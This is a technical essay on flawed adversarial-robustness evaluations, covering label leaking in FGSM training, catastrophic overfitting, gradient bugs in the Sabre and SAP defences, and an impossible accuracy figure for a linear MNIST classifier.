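By this definition, the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images two years earlier also leaked labels. Kurakin and colleagues counted 79 leaks among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, the budget that produced the most. Those leaks could have raised adversarial accuracy by at most 0.79 percentage points. The attack caused far more errors than the leaks removed, so adversarial accuracy stayed below clean accuracy and nobody noticed the leaking. Label leaking can therefore inflate adversarial accuracy without raising it above clean accuracy.

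The same researchers measured robustness by the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy. They remark that a successful attack should never push this ratio above 1, since that would imply that "the adversary is actually helpful", and they call attacks that do so defective. However, FGSM raised accuracy only for a network that had trained on it. In another of their experiments, FGSM at ε = 8 cut the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 from 76.8% to 37.9%.

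### How one step encodes the label

Let z_k be the network's raw score for class k and p_k the probability it gives that class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a picture x and a label y is

∇ₓL = Σ_k p_k ∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y

Only the last term depends on the label the attacker supplies. Changing the label from "cat" to "dog" changes the gradient by ∇ₓz_cat − ∇ₓz_dog, which will flip the gradient's sign at many pixels. After an FGSM step, thousands of pixels therefore each carry a little evidence about the label.

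*Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, an undated blog post, sets out much the same derivation and adds that pictures of one class tend to activate a network in similar ways. Their gradients, and hence their FGSM patterns, should then look alike. To test this, its author took the gradient signs of a small untrained network on MNIST and fitted a linear classifier to those patterns alone, without the pictures. It recovered the label about 96% of the time. (The post prints this figure as an error rate, but its argument only makes sense if it is an accuracy.)

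A trace of the label does not help by itself, because the step starts out in the direction that raises the loss. The network benefits only if its loss turns down again before the step reaches its full length. A toy network with a curved response shows how this can happen. It answers "positive" when its score is above zero, and the score is

m + v − 3v³

Here m is the evidence from the picture's content, which for simplicity the attack cannot change, and v is the value of one extra pixel, which is 0 in every clean picture. The attack can change v by at most 1 in either direction. Near v = 0 the score rises with v, so an attack on a "positive" picture lowers v. But a full step to v = −1 raises the score by −1 + 3 = 2. Suppose pictures A (m = 0.1) and B (m = −0.1) both have the correct label "positive".

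| | Score, A | Score, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.10 | −0.10 | 50% |
| FGSM with the correct label | 2.10 | 1.90 | 100% |
| FGSM with the label the network predicts | 2.10 | −2.10 | 50% |
| FGSM with the label "negative" | −1.90 | −2.10 | 0% |
| Many small steps with the correct label | −0.12 | −0.32 | 0% |

FGSM with the correct label produces a reversed ordering. Its single full step jumps across a dip in the score near v = −1/3, where the network gets both pictures wrong. An attack that takes small steps follows the score down into the dip and stops there. The network is not robust, and even FGSM can defeat it if the attacker supplies the wrong label.

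The blog post reports the same curve in a real network, a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM images in half of each batch. Its accuracy was 92.12% on clean images and 94.81% under FGSM at ε = 6. As the step size increased, the loss rose, peaked and then fell, and by ε = 6 it was lower than on clean images.

Training at a single budget, which leaves out the pictures that lie in the dip, cannot be the whole explanation. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for every training picture, and their network still scored well above its clean accuracy at all four test budgets.

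### Predicted labels and smaller steps

Kurakin and colleagues recommend giving the attack the network's predicted label, or choosing another method that doesn't use the correct label. Such an attack alters each picture without any outside information, so if the network still does better on the altered version, whatever helps it must already have been in the original.

Stepping towards the least likely class adds no new information about the label, because the network works out that class from the picture. This holds even if pictures of the same class often share a least likely class, which is why the blog post's author suspects that this method leaks the label too. The ImageNet results are consistent with this, since the network trained and tested with this method showed no reversal.

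Using the predicted label restores the normal ordering but doesn't make the test a good one. A network that always answers with the label used in the attack scores 100% under FGSM with the correct label. With the predicted label, it repeats its own clean answers, right or wrong, so its adversarial accuracy equals its clean accuracy. This result looks like perfect robustness but is not evidence of it. The toy network does this in the third row of its table.

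Training on single-step attacks that avoided the correct label also left ImageNet networks almost defenceless against a many-step attack. In the main experiment with this method, Kurakin and colleagues measured 77.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 74.5% under the single-step attack at ε = 8, so adversarial accuracy no longer exceeded clean accuracy. When they took many small steps towards the least likely class, a network trained in the same way was only 3.0% accurate, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

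Taking many small steps removes the leak, probably in part because the attack can settle in a region of high loss that a single step would jump across. Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that the results of many steps are more varied and less predictable, which would make any trace of the label harder to learn.

The steps do have to be small. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained networks against PGD with a budget of 16/255 and varied the number and size of the steps. When the steps were 12/255 or larger, taking more of them did not keep the networks robust. Steps that large can jump across the dip, as FGSM does.

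### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers have kept using single-step training because it takes little compute. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, writes that multi-step training takes an order of magnitude more compute than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues describe FGSM training as the min-max problem with its inner maximum replaced by a linear approximation. FGSM training often works for a while, and the network becomes fairly resistant to PGD as well, but that resistance can then vanish within a few epochs.

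This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) describes accuracy under PGD dropping suddenly to 0% while accuracy under FGSM rises to 100%. The paper attributes this to training only on perturbations of the maximum size, which distorts the decision boundary and leaves the loss surface highly curved.

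He and colleagues compared networks with and without the collapse on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. They used a ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no collapse | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-18, after collapse | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, no collapse | 76.4% | 51.2% | 45.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, after collapse | 79.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

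The collapsed ResNet-18 misclassified 24.1% of the clean images but at most 0.7% of the images attacked with FGSM. The attack must therefore have corrected at least 97% of the network's errors while making it misclassify hardly any images it had classified correctly. Based on the PGD result, the network's robust accuracy is at most 0.1%.

Most of the extra accuracy depended on a single channel in the network's first layer. In the ResNet-18, that layer has 64 channels, each of which computes one kind of feature across the whole picture. When He and colleagues removed the channel whose output varied most, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. In the WideResNet, whose first layer has only 16 channels, removing one channel lowered accuracy under FGSM by 92.4 points and clean accuracy by 10.4, so the removed channel mattered more to clean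 accuracy there.

When they continued to train the ResNet-18 without that channel, it regained some resistance to PGD for a few epochs and then collapsed again. The channel was clearly important, but the network could exploit FGSM without it.

### Swapping the label

Removing a channel shows that the network processes FGSM pictures differently from clean ones, but not that it has picked up the label from the FGSM change. To test for this, He and colleagues gave each picture a random label, computed the FGSM change from that label, and counted how often the network's answer matched the random label.

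With ten classes, a random label matches an ordinary network's answer about 10% of the time. An FGSM step computed from that label should lower the match rate, because the step is meant to make the label less likely. After the collapse, the match rate rose above 90% for the network trained and tested at 16/255. For example, when the attack used the label "lorry" to alter a picture of a cat, the network usually classified the altered picture as "lorry".

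This experiment is decisive because it changes only the label supplied to the attack and keeps the picture the same. If the perturbation did not affect the collapsed network's answers, the match rate would be about 10%. The match rate would also be about 10% if the perturbation made the real content easier to recognise, since the network would then answer "cat" more reliably. Only information about the supplied label can move the answers towards it. The test does not show how the network developed this response, and a network whose gradients oppose the attacker's could also move towards the swapped label.

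At 8/255, the budget of the 99.3% result, the match rate was only about 40%. About a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, and the network nearly always predicts those, which accounts for 10 of the 40 points. The other 30 come from the nine tenths of pictures with a wrong label, so the network predicted the wrong label on roughly a third of them. The same calculation for 16/255 gives about 89%.

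So at the smaller budget, the picture's content still had a substantial effect on the network's predictions. This is compatible with 99.3% accuracy under ordinary FGSM, where the trace and the content point to the same class. The trace only has to decide the prediction on pictures that are hard for the network to classify, and the gains come from those pictures. He and colleagues plotted these match rates for training pictures and report similar results on the test set.

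They also attacked a single test picture with FGSM at 16/255, once for each of the ten possible labels, and gradually increased the step size. Small steps fooled the network, but as the step approached its full size, the network became more confident in the supplied label, whichever it was. The real network thus behaved much like the toy one, and was also vulnerable to FGSM with a wrong label. Its prediction matched the supplied label on 89% of wrongly labelled pictures, so its accuracy under this attack is at most about 11%.

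### Collapse without a reversed ordering

Pan gives a somewhat different account of the same failure. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 8/255, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed near the harmful direction. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, above the clean accuracy Pan gives for the first checkpoint after the collapse.

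Pan reads this as gradient masking and calls the training attack "a no-op", meaning that the network was in effect training on clean pictures. This reading fits the rise in clean accuracy but not the label-swap test, because an attack with no effect would have left the match rate at 10%. It also cannot explain how FGSM corrected nearly all of the collapsed ResNet-18's errors. The two groups used different training settings, and their networks may have differed in how much they relied on the label.

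Pan's main finding is compatible with either reading. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% of its level along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along the same line. The training loss therefore provided almost no pressure to undo the collapse, whatever the network was doing with the FGSM images.

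Collapse often occurs without a reversed ordering. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report eight collapsed networks, covering two architectures, two datasets and two single-step training methods. Only one was more accurate under FGSM than on clean pictures. These are the four that trained with a random start before the FGSM step:

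| Network after collapse | Clean | Random noise only | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.80% | 83.16% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.22% | 80.56% | 80.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 39.40% | 52.36% | 47.41% | 0.00% |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 50.30% | 51.80% | 50.00% | 0.00% |

In the third row, accuracy is higher on the FGSM pictures (47.41%) than on the clean ones (39.40%), but leaked label information may not be the cause. The random noise added before the FGSM step contains no information about the label, and it raised accuracy by 13 points on its own. Accuracy was 5 points lower on the FGSM pictures than on the pictures with only noise.

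A more likely cause is that this training method uses only perturbed pictures, so the clean ones were unfamiliar to the network. Kurakin and colleagues largely avoided the problem by keeping half of each batch clean. The ResNet-18 of He and colleagues was also trained only on perturbed pictures, so unfamiliarity may have contributed to its 23-point gap, but it cannot explain why the answers moved towards a swapped label.

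Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training pictures so that the network later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. On their account, FGSM supplies a faint trigger for each class and the network learns to respond to it. In their maps, the perturbations for different classes were clearly separate before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. This suggests that most of each perturbation had nothing to do with the class, so the trigger must be very faint.

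A stronger trace of the label can keep a network from learning the pictures themselves. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures in which they had planted a fixed pattern for each class, with a budget of 6/255. It scored 10.05% on clean test pictures, no better than guessing, because the patterns were so much easier to learn than the pictures that it learned almost nothing else.

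### Taking the label out of the training attack

If the network exploits a trace of the label, removing the trace during training should prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues tried this by adding a loss term that discourages perturbations from resembling the average for their class, and it prevented the collapse in all eight combinations. For the CIFAR-100 network with the reversed ordering, clean accuracy rose from 39.40% to 48.70% and accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from zero to 10.82%, so the network became more robust even though its accuracy under FGSM fell from 47.41% to 22.58%.

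The extra term's success is weaker evidence for label leaking than the label-swap test, because many other changes also prevent the collapse. *SORA* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, lists random starts, regularisation and adaptive step sizes among existing remedies, and most of these do not target the label.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct sign of the trace. After a collapse, adding the perturbation computed for certain pictures to different pictures made the network much more likely to predict the intended label, so the information was not tied to the picture it came from.

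Their remedy uses a plain grey image, which has no content. For each class, the training program computes the FGSM perturbation of this image, which gives a pattern for that label. It then randomly adds this pattern to the training picture or subtracts it before computing the actual attack. The label no longer goes with a predictable change, so learning to detect one helps the network less. In Pan's later comparison, networks trained this way had 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM training and 50.49% for the best multi-step method.

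*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) links the collapse to "label flipping", in which the training attacks lose much of their effect, and finds a strong connection with attacks that start from images the network already misclassifies. Its method softens the labels in these cases and adjusts the loss.

### Would a smaller training set strengthen the effect?

None of the experiments described here varies only the number of training images. Comparing datasets also tells us little about the effect of training set size. The label leak pushed adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, but was barely detectable on MNIST, which has 60,000. This is probably because the MNIST classifier made few errors on clean images, leaving few for the leaked labels to correct.

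CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so it has 500 images per class instead of 5,000. The one reversal among the eight collapsed networks was on CIFAR-100. This is hard to attribute to the smaller classes, because CIFAR-100 is also the harder task and random noise raised accuracy more than FGSM did.

A small training set would probably widen an existing gap between adversarial and clean accuracy because, as suggested for the reduced CIFAR-10 set, the model makes more errors on clean images that the label's trace in the perturbation can correct. The trace itself may be no harder to learn, since the training program computes a new perturbation each time it uses an image. However, adversarial training can also act as a regulariser when data are scarce, which would raise clean accuracy and narrow the gap.

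Researchers could separate these effects with fairly little compute by training the same network with FGSM on 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and measuring clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and the match rate with swapped labels. If the gap widened on smaller sets while the match rate stayed level, those sets would be leaving more errors for the label to correct. A match rate that rose with the gap would mean that scarce data was making the network depend more on the trace.

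## A speech classifier whose accuracy rose under attack: the Sabre defence

Unlike label leaking, which develops while a network trains, the Sabre case involves a fault in the code that tested the finished model. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented *Sabre*, a defence against adversarial examples, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. On a set of speech recordings, they reported accuracy about 12 percentage points higher under attack than without it. Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, found that one line of their evaluation code gave the attacks a wrong gradient. Correcting that line reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

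The wrong gradient explains why the attacks failed. The rise in accuracy is harder to explain, because a failed attack would normally leave accuracy about where it was. Scarce training data is an unlikely reason, because the recordings come from Speech Commands, a public collection of more than 60,000 short clips of single spoken words.

### What Sabre does to an input

Sabre cleans each input before classifying it, in two stages called adaptive spectral filtering and input reconstruction. Spectral filtering in general splits a signal into slowly and rapidly varying components, then weakens some of them. Adversarial changes often contain a lot of rapid variation, so a filter may remove much of the change and keep most of the content. A neural network then rebuilds the input from what is left. The method works on both sound and pictures, and Diallo and Patras present it as a defence against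 white-box attacks.

Write t for the whole clean-up and h for the classifier behind it, so that the defended model computes h(t(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker needs is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL, with u = t(x)

Here ∇ᵤL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned input, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the cleaned input with respect to the original input. An attack on the defended model needs both factors. If J(x) is missing or wrong, the attack may use up its allowed perturbation on changes that the clean-up removes.

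### More steps, higher accuracy

These are the Speech Commands results. The last column is calculated from the accuracies, assuming that the attack turned no correct answers into wrong ones. If it did turn any, the true share would be higher.

| Attack | Accuracy | Change from clean | Minimum share of original errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.57% | – | – |
| FGSM | 91.21% | +7.64 | 47% |
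| PGD, 7 steps | 95.40% | +11.83 | 72% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 95.68% | +12.11 | 74% |

Accuracy was higher under all three attacks than on the untouched recordings, so every attack did less harm than no attack at all. The order of the three attacked figures is a further warning. PGD normally does more harm than FGSM, and more steps should do at least as much harm as fewer, but accuracy rose from FGSM to 7-step PGD and rose again with more steps. The last rise, of 0.28 points, could easily be chance. The 4.19-point rise from FGSM to 7-step PGD is too large for that, since it would be nearly four standard errors even on a test set of only 1,000 recordings.

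Label leaking of the kind seen on ImageNet is also an unlikely cause, because many small attack steps removed the effect there but enlarged it on Speech Commands.

PGD with 20 steps can do worse than PGD with 7 on some inputs, because it can overshoot or settle in a poor local optimum. An attack that started from the unmodified input and kept the most harmful version found so far could never do worse with more steps. A large rise in accuracy under a stronger attack therefore suggests gradient masking. Masking can occur even when the gradient is not zero. The criterion in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) is whether the gradient usefully lines up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

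Attack results can also be irregular when the perturbation budget ε increases rather than the number of steps. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers for marks on ballot papers. The results of a PGD-type attack on one network did not change steadily as ε increased, and other networks gave gradients of exactly zero. The paper traces the problem to the rounding of extremely confident predictions, as in Croce and Hein's example. Irregular attack results alone are therefore not enough to show that there is a mistake in the code.

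### Better than chance on a grey picture

Another of Sabre's results was impossible as a claim about robust accuracy, whatever its clean accuracy. On MNIST, Diallo and Patras reported more than 60% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives a short proof that this cannot be right:

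1. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey.
2. At ε = 0.5, an attacker may therefore turn every picture into the same plain grey square.
3. A classifier has to give that square one answer, which is correct only for pictures of one class.

With ten equally common digits, robust accuracy is at most 10%. MNIST's test set has slightly more ones than other digits, so a classifier that called the grey square a "1" would reach 11.35%. No training method or clean-up stage can raise this limit, because the pictures are identical when they reach the model.

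A reader can apply the proof to a published graph without gradients or access to the model. The proof also works when accuracy falls as the attack budget grows, as expected. Accuracy on that graph did fall, but by much less than it should have.

As with adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy, the result is impossible only as a measure of robust accuracy. The researchers may really have measured more than 60%, but with an attack that lowered accuracy less than pasting in a grey square would. Carlini found a more extreme case in a paper from the previous year's S&P conference, which reported an attack success rate of about 30% with a budget of 2.5, even though a budget of 1.0 already lets the attacker replace any picture with any other.

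### The faulty line

The fault lay in the use of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018. Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. BPDA runs that step normally when the model computes its answer, but uses the gradient of a similar, smoother function when the attack works backwards from the loss to the input. If the step changes the input only slightly, the usual substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This means leaving J(x) out of the formula above.

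The Sabre code wrapped the whole clean-up in BPDA, perhaps in good faith, since BPDA is a standard tool for attacking defences that process their inputs. But the software could compute a usable gradient through the clean-up, and the wrapper replaced it with an approximation. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, had warned that BPDA often makes attacks perform worse unless it is applied very carefully.

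An invented example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose a "recording" consists of four numbers, and the clean-up replaces each of them by their average, m. A linear classifier with the weights 3, 1, −1 and −1 then gives the score

3m + m − m − m = 2m

and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The correct way to lower the score is to lower all four numbers. An attack that leaves out J(x) looks only at the weights, so it lowers the first two numbers and raises the last two. The average stays the same and the attack achieves nothing. The defended model looks perfectly robust, although anyone who turns the whole recording down can change its answer.

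Carlini's correction only removed the wrapper. The defence's output stayed the same for every input, because BPDA affects only the backward computation, so damage to the defence cannot explain the fall to 0%. The result also shows that the robust accuracy is exactly 0%, since accuracy cannot be lower.

### Three further versions

Carlini told Diallo and Patras about the fault before publishing. They replied that their first release of the code had been incomplete and supplied a new version, with a component the conference paper had not described. They said the omitted details were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that if the defence was insecure without the component, the paper should have described it, and if the component was unnecessary, it could not be the answer to the attack.

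Research code is often incomplete, so the first half of the reply is believable. The second half is hard to accept because the version without the component had no robustness.

The new component rounds the input, and the code sets the precision from the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, the formula gives zero decimal places, so every pixel becomes either 0 or 1. This does protect MNIST, because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white, and a pixel that an attacker moves from 0 to 0.3 returns to 0. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, the formula gives one decimal place. Colour photographs contain values across the whole range, and if those values are spread evenly, an attacker can push about 31% of them across a rounding boundary in any chosen direction. Each one that crosses moves by 0.1, so rounding removes little of the attack's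 average effect.

The first evaluation had failed because it included a BPDA wrapper, but rounding does need BPDA because its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The new version instead used a differentiable approximation to rounding, which did not give the attack useful gradients. Carlini wrapped that single line in BPDA and broke the defence again.

Diallo and Patras replied that the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini wrote to them six times in six weeks asking for the details and also contacted the conference's programme chairs, then published on 6 May 2024 without the details. New code with about 300 lines of changes arrived at the end of May, and Carlini broke it by commenting out one line. Carlini's paper on Sabre, last revised on 1 July, also covers a third change to the defence and a fourth break.

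Other attacks on the successive versions gave mixed results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models write attacks on dozens of published defences, including three versions of Sabre, and tested each defence on 1,000 pictures. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.1% on the first version and from 87.9% to 18.6% on the third, but only from 99.4% to 99.2% on the second. Accuracies above 99% suggest that the second test used MNIST, where rounding to black and white should help. The automated attacks may also have been poor, since the same language models failed against most of the defences that came from real research code.

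### Why did accuracy rise?

A failed attack usually changes accuracy much less than the attacks on Speech Commands did. Two of the automated attacks on the third version of Sabre left its accuracy at 88.3% and 88.2%, compared with 87.9% on clean pictures. Luck is enough to explain a difference of three or four pictures in a thousand, but the 12-point rise on Speech Commands needs another explanation.

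Diallo and Patras gave two reasons for the rise in accuracy under attack, in a reply that Carlini quotes. One is that the clean recordings contain noise, which the defence removes. The other is that the attacks also alter inputs that the model already misclassifies, and may correct some of them.

The point about misclassified inputs is true of every gain, so it doesn't explain why there were so many gains and so few losses. Noise removal is also an incomplete explanation, because the defence cleans unattacked recordings too. It could explain the gains if the filter adapts to the disturbance it detects. An attacked recording would then get stronger filtering, which might also remove the recording's own noise. Adding random noise of the same size as the attack would test this, because accuracy should then rise as well.

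Carlini answers that, even so, returning the input unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper. This refutes the claim of robustness, but noise removal could still have caused the rise in accuracy, since a very weak attack can also happen to trigger better filtering.

The faulty gradient might have caused the rise directly. Take the invented recording again, but give the classifier the weights 5, −1, −1 and −1. They also add up to 2, so the defended model still scores every recording 2m and gives exactly the same answers as before. The attack without J(x) now lowers one number and raises three, which increases the average. Suppose recordings A (m = 0.1) and B (m = −0.1) are both "positive" and the budget is 0.3:

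| | Score, A | Score, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 | −0.2 | 50% |
| Correct gradient, either set of weights | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0% |
| Faulty gradient, weights 3, 1, −1, −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 50% |
| Faulty gradient, weights 5, −1, −1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Same faulty gradient, step reversed | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0% |

The two defended models behave identically, but the same coding mistake has no effect in one case and corrects every error in the other. Whether a wrong gradient leaves accuracy unchanged or raises it therefore depends on details unrelated to robustness.

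The final version of Sabre behaved something like the last two rows. PGD raised its accuracy to 100%, and when Carlini reversed the sign of the step, accuracy fell to 4%. The attack had been moving inputs in a direction that helped the classifier, though Carlini did not establish why. The code had changed three times by then, so this result is only a hint about the original Speech Commands figures. If the original attack had the same fault, accuracy should indeed have risen with the number of steps.

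Part of the gap could also come from how the code uses the perturbation budget. Sabre takes the budget as a setting, and the second version rounds its input only when that setting is above zero. If the clean figure came from a run with the budget set to zero, the clean and attacked figures belong to two different models, and the inequality does not apply to them. This would not explain why accuracy was 4 points higher under PGD than under FGSM, unless the budget differed between those runs too.

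Neither side has established why accuracy rose. Rerunning the original code with the step reversed, and with the same budget setting for clean and attacked recordings, would probably decide between these explanations.

### A fault that made a defence look weaker

Attackers also make coding mistakes. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), a defence that Dhillon and others proposed in 2018, randomly sets some of a trained network's neurons to zero each time the network runs, which makes the gradient harder to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested their own re-implementation of SAP that year and concluded that it made an ordinary network no more robust. Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini jointly reported that the re-implementation had been wrong.

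SAP chooses which neurons to keep by repeated random draws. A neuron's chance p of being picked in one draw is proportional to the size of its output, so after r draws it survives with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

The method divides each surviving output by q to keep the total signal about the same. The original design uses as many draws as the layer has neurons and averages the network's predictions over several runs. Carlini, who wrote the re-implementation and took sole responsibility for the error, left out the averaging. This made the network less accurate on clean pictures, and he had to double the number of draws to restore the published accuracy of about 83%. For a neuron of average output in a large layer, doubling the draws lowers the chance of removal from about 37% to about 14%. The attack was therefore tested against a much milder form of the defence.

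With results averaged over 100 runs and the original number of draws, the published attack no longer worked, and SAP kept the accuracy its inventors had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack made the network give a chosen wrong answer on fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 0.031. But pictures altered using the undefended network succeeded against SAP 70% of the time. This transfer attack should not have beaten the white-box attack, so Dhillon and Carlini suspected gradient masking.

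The repaired attack used BPDA, running the defended network forwards with some neurons randomly removed but taking the gradient from the ordinary network. This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. BPDA had hidden Sabre's weakness, but it worked against SAP because the ordinary network's gradient was a good guide to the defended network's.

The original verdict on SAP was therefore nearly right, although the 2018 experiment had not established it. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for a different number of draws should have alerted the attackers, and that the mistake was discovered only because both groups had released their code.

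## An impossible entry in a table for a linear classifier

Sabre's reversed ordering was possible because the attack was far from the worst case. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst-case attack exactly. Yet in the version of their paper from the 2019 ICLR machine learning conference, Tsipras and colleagues report a linear classifier with 70.05% accuracy on clean test pictures and 74.65% under attack.

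The classifier separates fives from sevens in MNIST. It has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, plus a constant. The researchers trained it for 100 epochs with the cross-entropy loss, once normally and once adversarially. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.2, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Clean, training set | Clean, test set | Attacked, training set | Attacked, test set | Sum of absolute weights |
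|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.38% | 92.10% | 13.69% | 14.95% | 41.08 |
| Adversarial | 94.05% | 70.05% | 76.05% | 74.65% | 13.69 |

The problem is in the second row. The attack lowers the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy by 18 points on the training set, as expected, but seems to raise it by 4.6 points on the test set. The clean test accuracy is the odd one out, because clean accuracy falls by 24 points from training set to test set, while accuracy under attack falls by only 1.4.

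### The exact worst-case attack

Let the label y be +1 for a seven and −1 for a five. The classifier answers "seven" when its score w·x + b is above zero. Its margin on a picture is

m = y(w·x + b)

which is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. An attack that adds δ to the picture changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is the sum of y·wᵢ·δᵢ over all pixels i. Each term involves only one pixel, so the attacker can minimise each of them separately. With every δᵢ between −ε and ε, the lowest possible value of a term is −ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by choosing δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the terms gives

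worst-case margin = m − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses Hölder's inequality to derive the same result for a family of budgets. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, for example, the margin falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w.

The attack lowers the margin by the same amount for every picture. For the adversarially trained classifier, that amount is 0.2 × 13.69, or about 2.74, so a picture is still classified correctly after the attack only if its clean margin was above 2.74. With this loss, a margin of m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for the correct label, which is 94% at m = 2.74. If 74.65% of the test pictures were still classified correctly after the attack, the classifier must have given the correct label a probability of at least 94% on all of them before it, so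 its clean accuracy cannot have been only 70.05%.

A small example has three pixels, weights 2, −1 and 1, and b = −0.5. The absolute weights sum to 4, so at ε = 0.2 the attack lowers every margin by 0.8.

| Digit | Pixels | Clean margin | Margin after attack | Margin after attack, pixels kept between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.90, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Seven | 0.65, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
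| Seven | 0.10, 0.50, 0.20 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Five | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The last column accounts for clipping, which returns any pixel that leaves the valid range to 0 or 1. Clipping weakens the attack: the second picture is still classified correctly because its third pixel is already black and can't go lower. This effect is probably large on MNIST, where most of the background is black. But clipping only shortens the harmful step at some pixels, sometimes to zero, and never reverses it. Margins still can't rise, so a clipped attack can't correct a wrong answer either.

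A badly tuned attack would not explain the entry, because it could not increase the margin. FGSM is already the worst-case attack on a linear classifier, and every step of PGD moves in the same direction because the signs of the gradient never change. Too few steps would reduce the margin by less than possible, and a gradient that rounds to zero would leave it unchanged.

PGD could raise a margin only through its random starting point, and only slightly. If the weights were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, a random start would typically move the margin by about 0.06, compared with 2.74 for the full attack, and would lower margins as often as it raised them. To produce a gain of 4.6 points this way, the attack would have had to do almost nothing after the start, but elsewhere in the table it cut the ordinary classifier's test accuracy to 14.95%.

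### Do the percentages fit the test set?

If the attack did not cause the discrepancy, the two figures must come from different pictures or different models, or one of them must be wrong. The printed percentages alone allow a partial check, which the attacked accuracies on reduced CIFAR-10 failed. It involves multiplying a figure by the number of pictures, rounding to the nearest whole number, dividing by the number of pictures, and comparing the result with the printed figure.

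MNIST's test set contains 892 fives and 1,028 sevens, 1,920 pictures in all.

| Printed test accuracy | Nearest count out of 1,920 | What that count gives | Count out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.10% | 1,768 | 92.08% | 1,842 |
| 70.05% | 1,345 | 70.05% | 1,401 |
| 14.95% | 287 | 14.95% | 299 |
| 74.65% | 1,433 | 74.64% | 1,493 |

Two of the four figures do not fit 1,920 pictures, while all four fit 2,000 exactly. A percentage with two decimals fits 2,000 by luck one time in five, so four lucky fits in a row would happen about once in 625 tries. (The same check is useless for the training figures. There are 11,686 training pictures of these digits, and with that many, some count will match any two-decimal percentage.)

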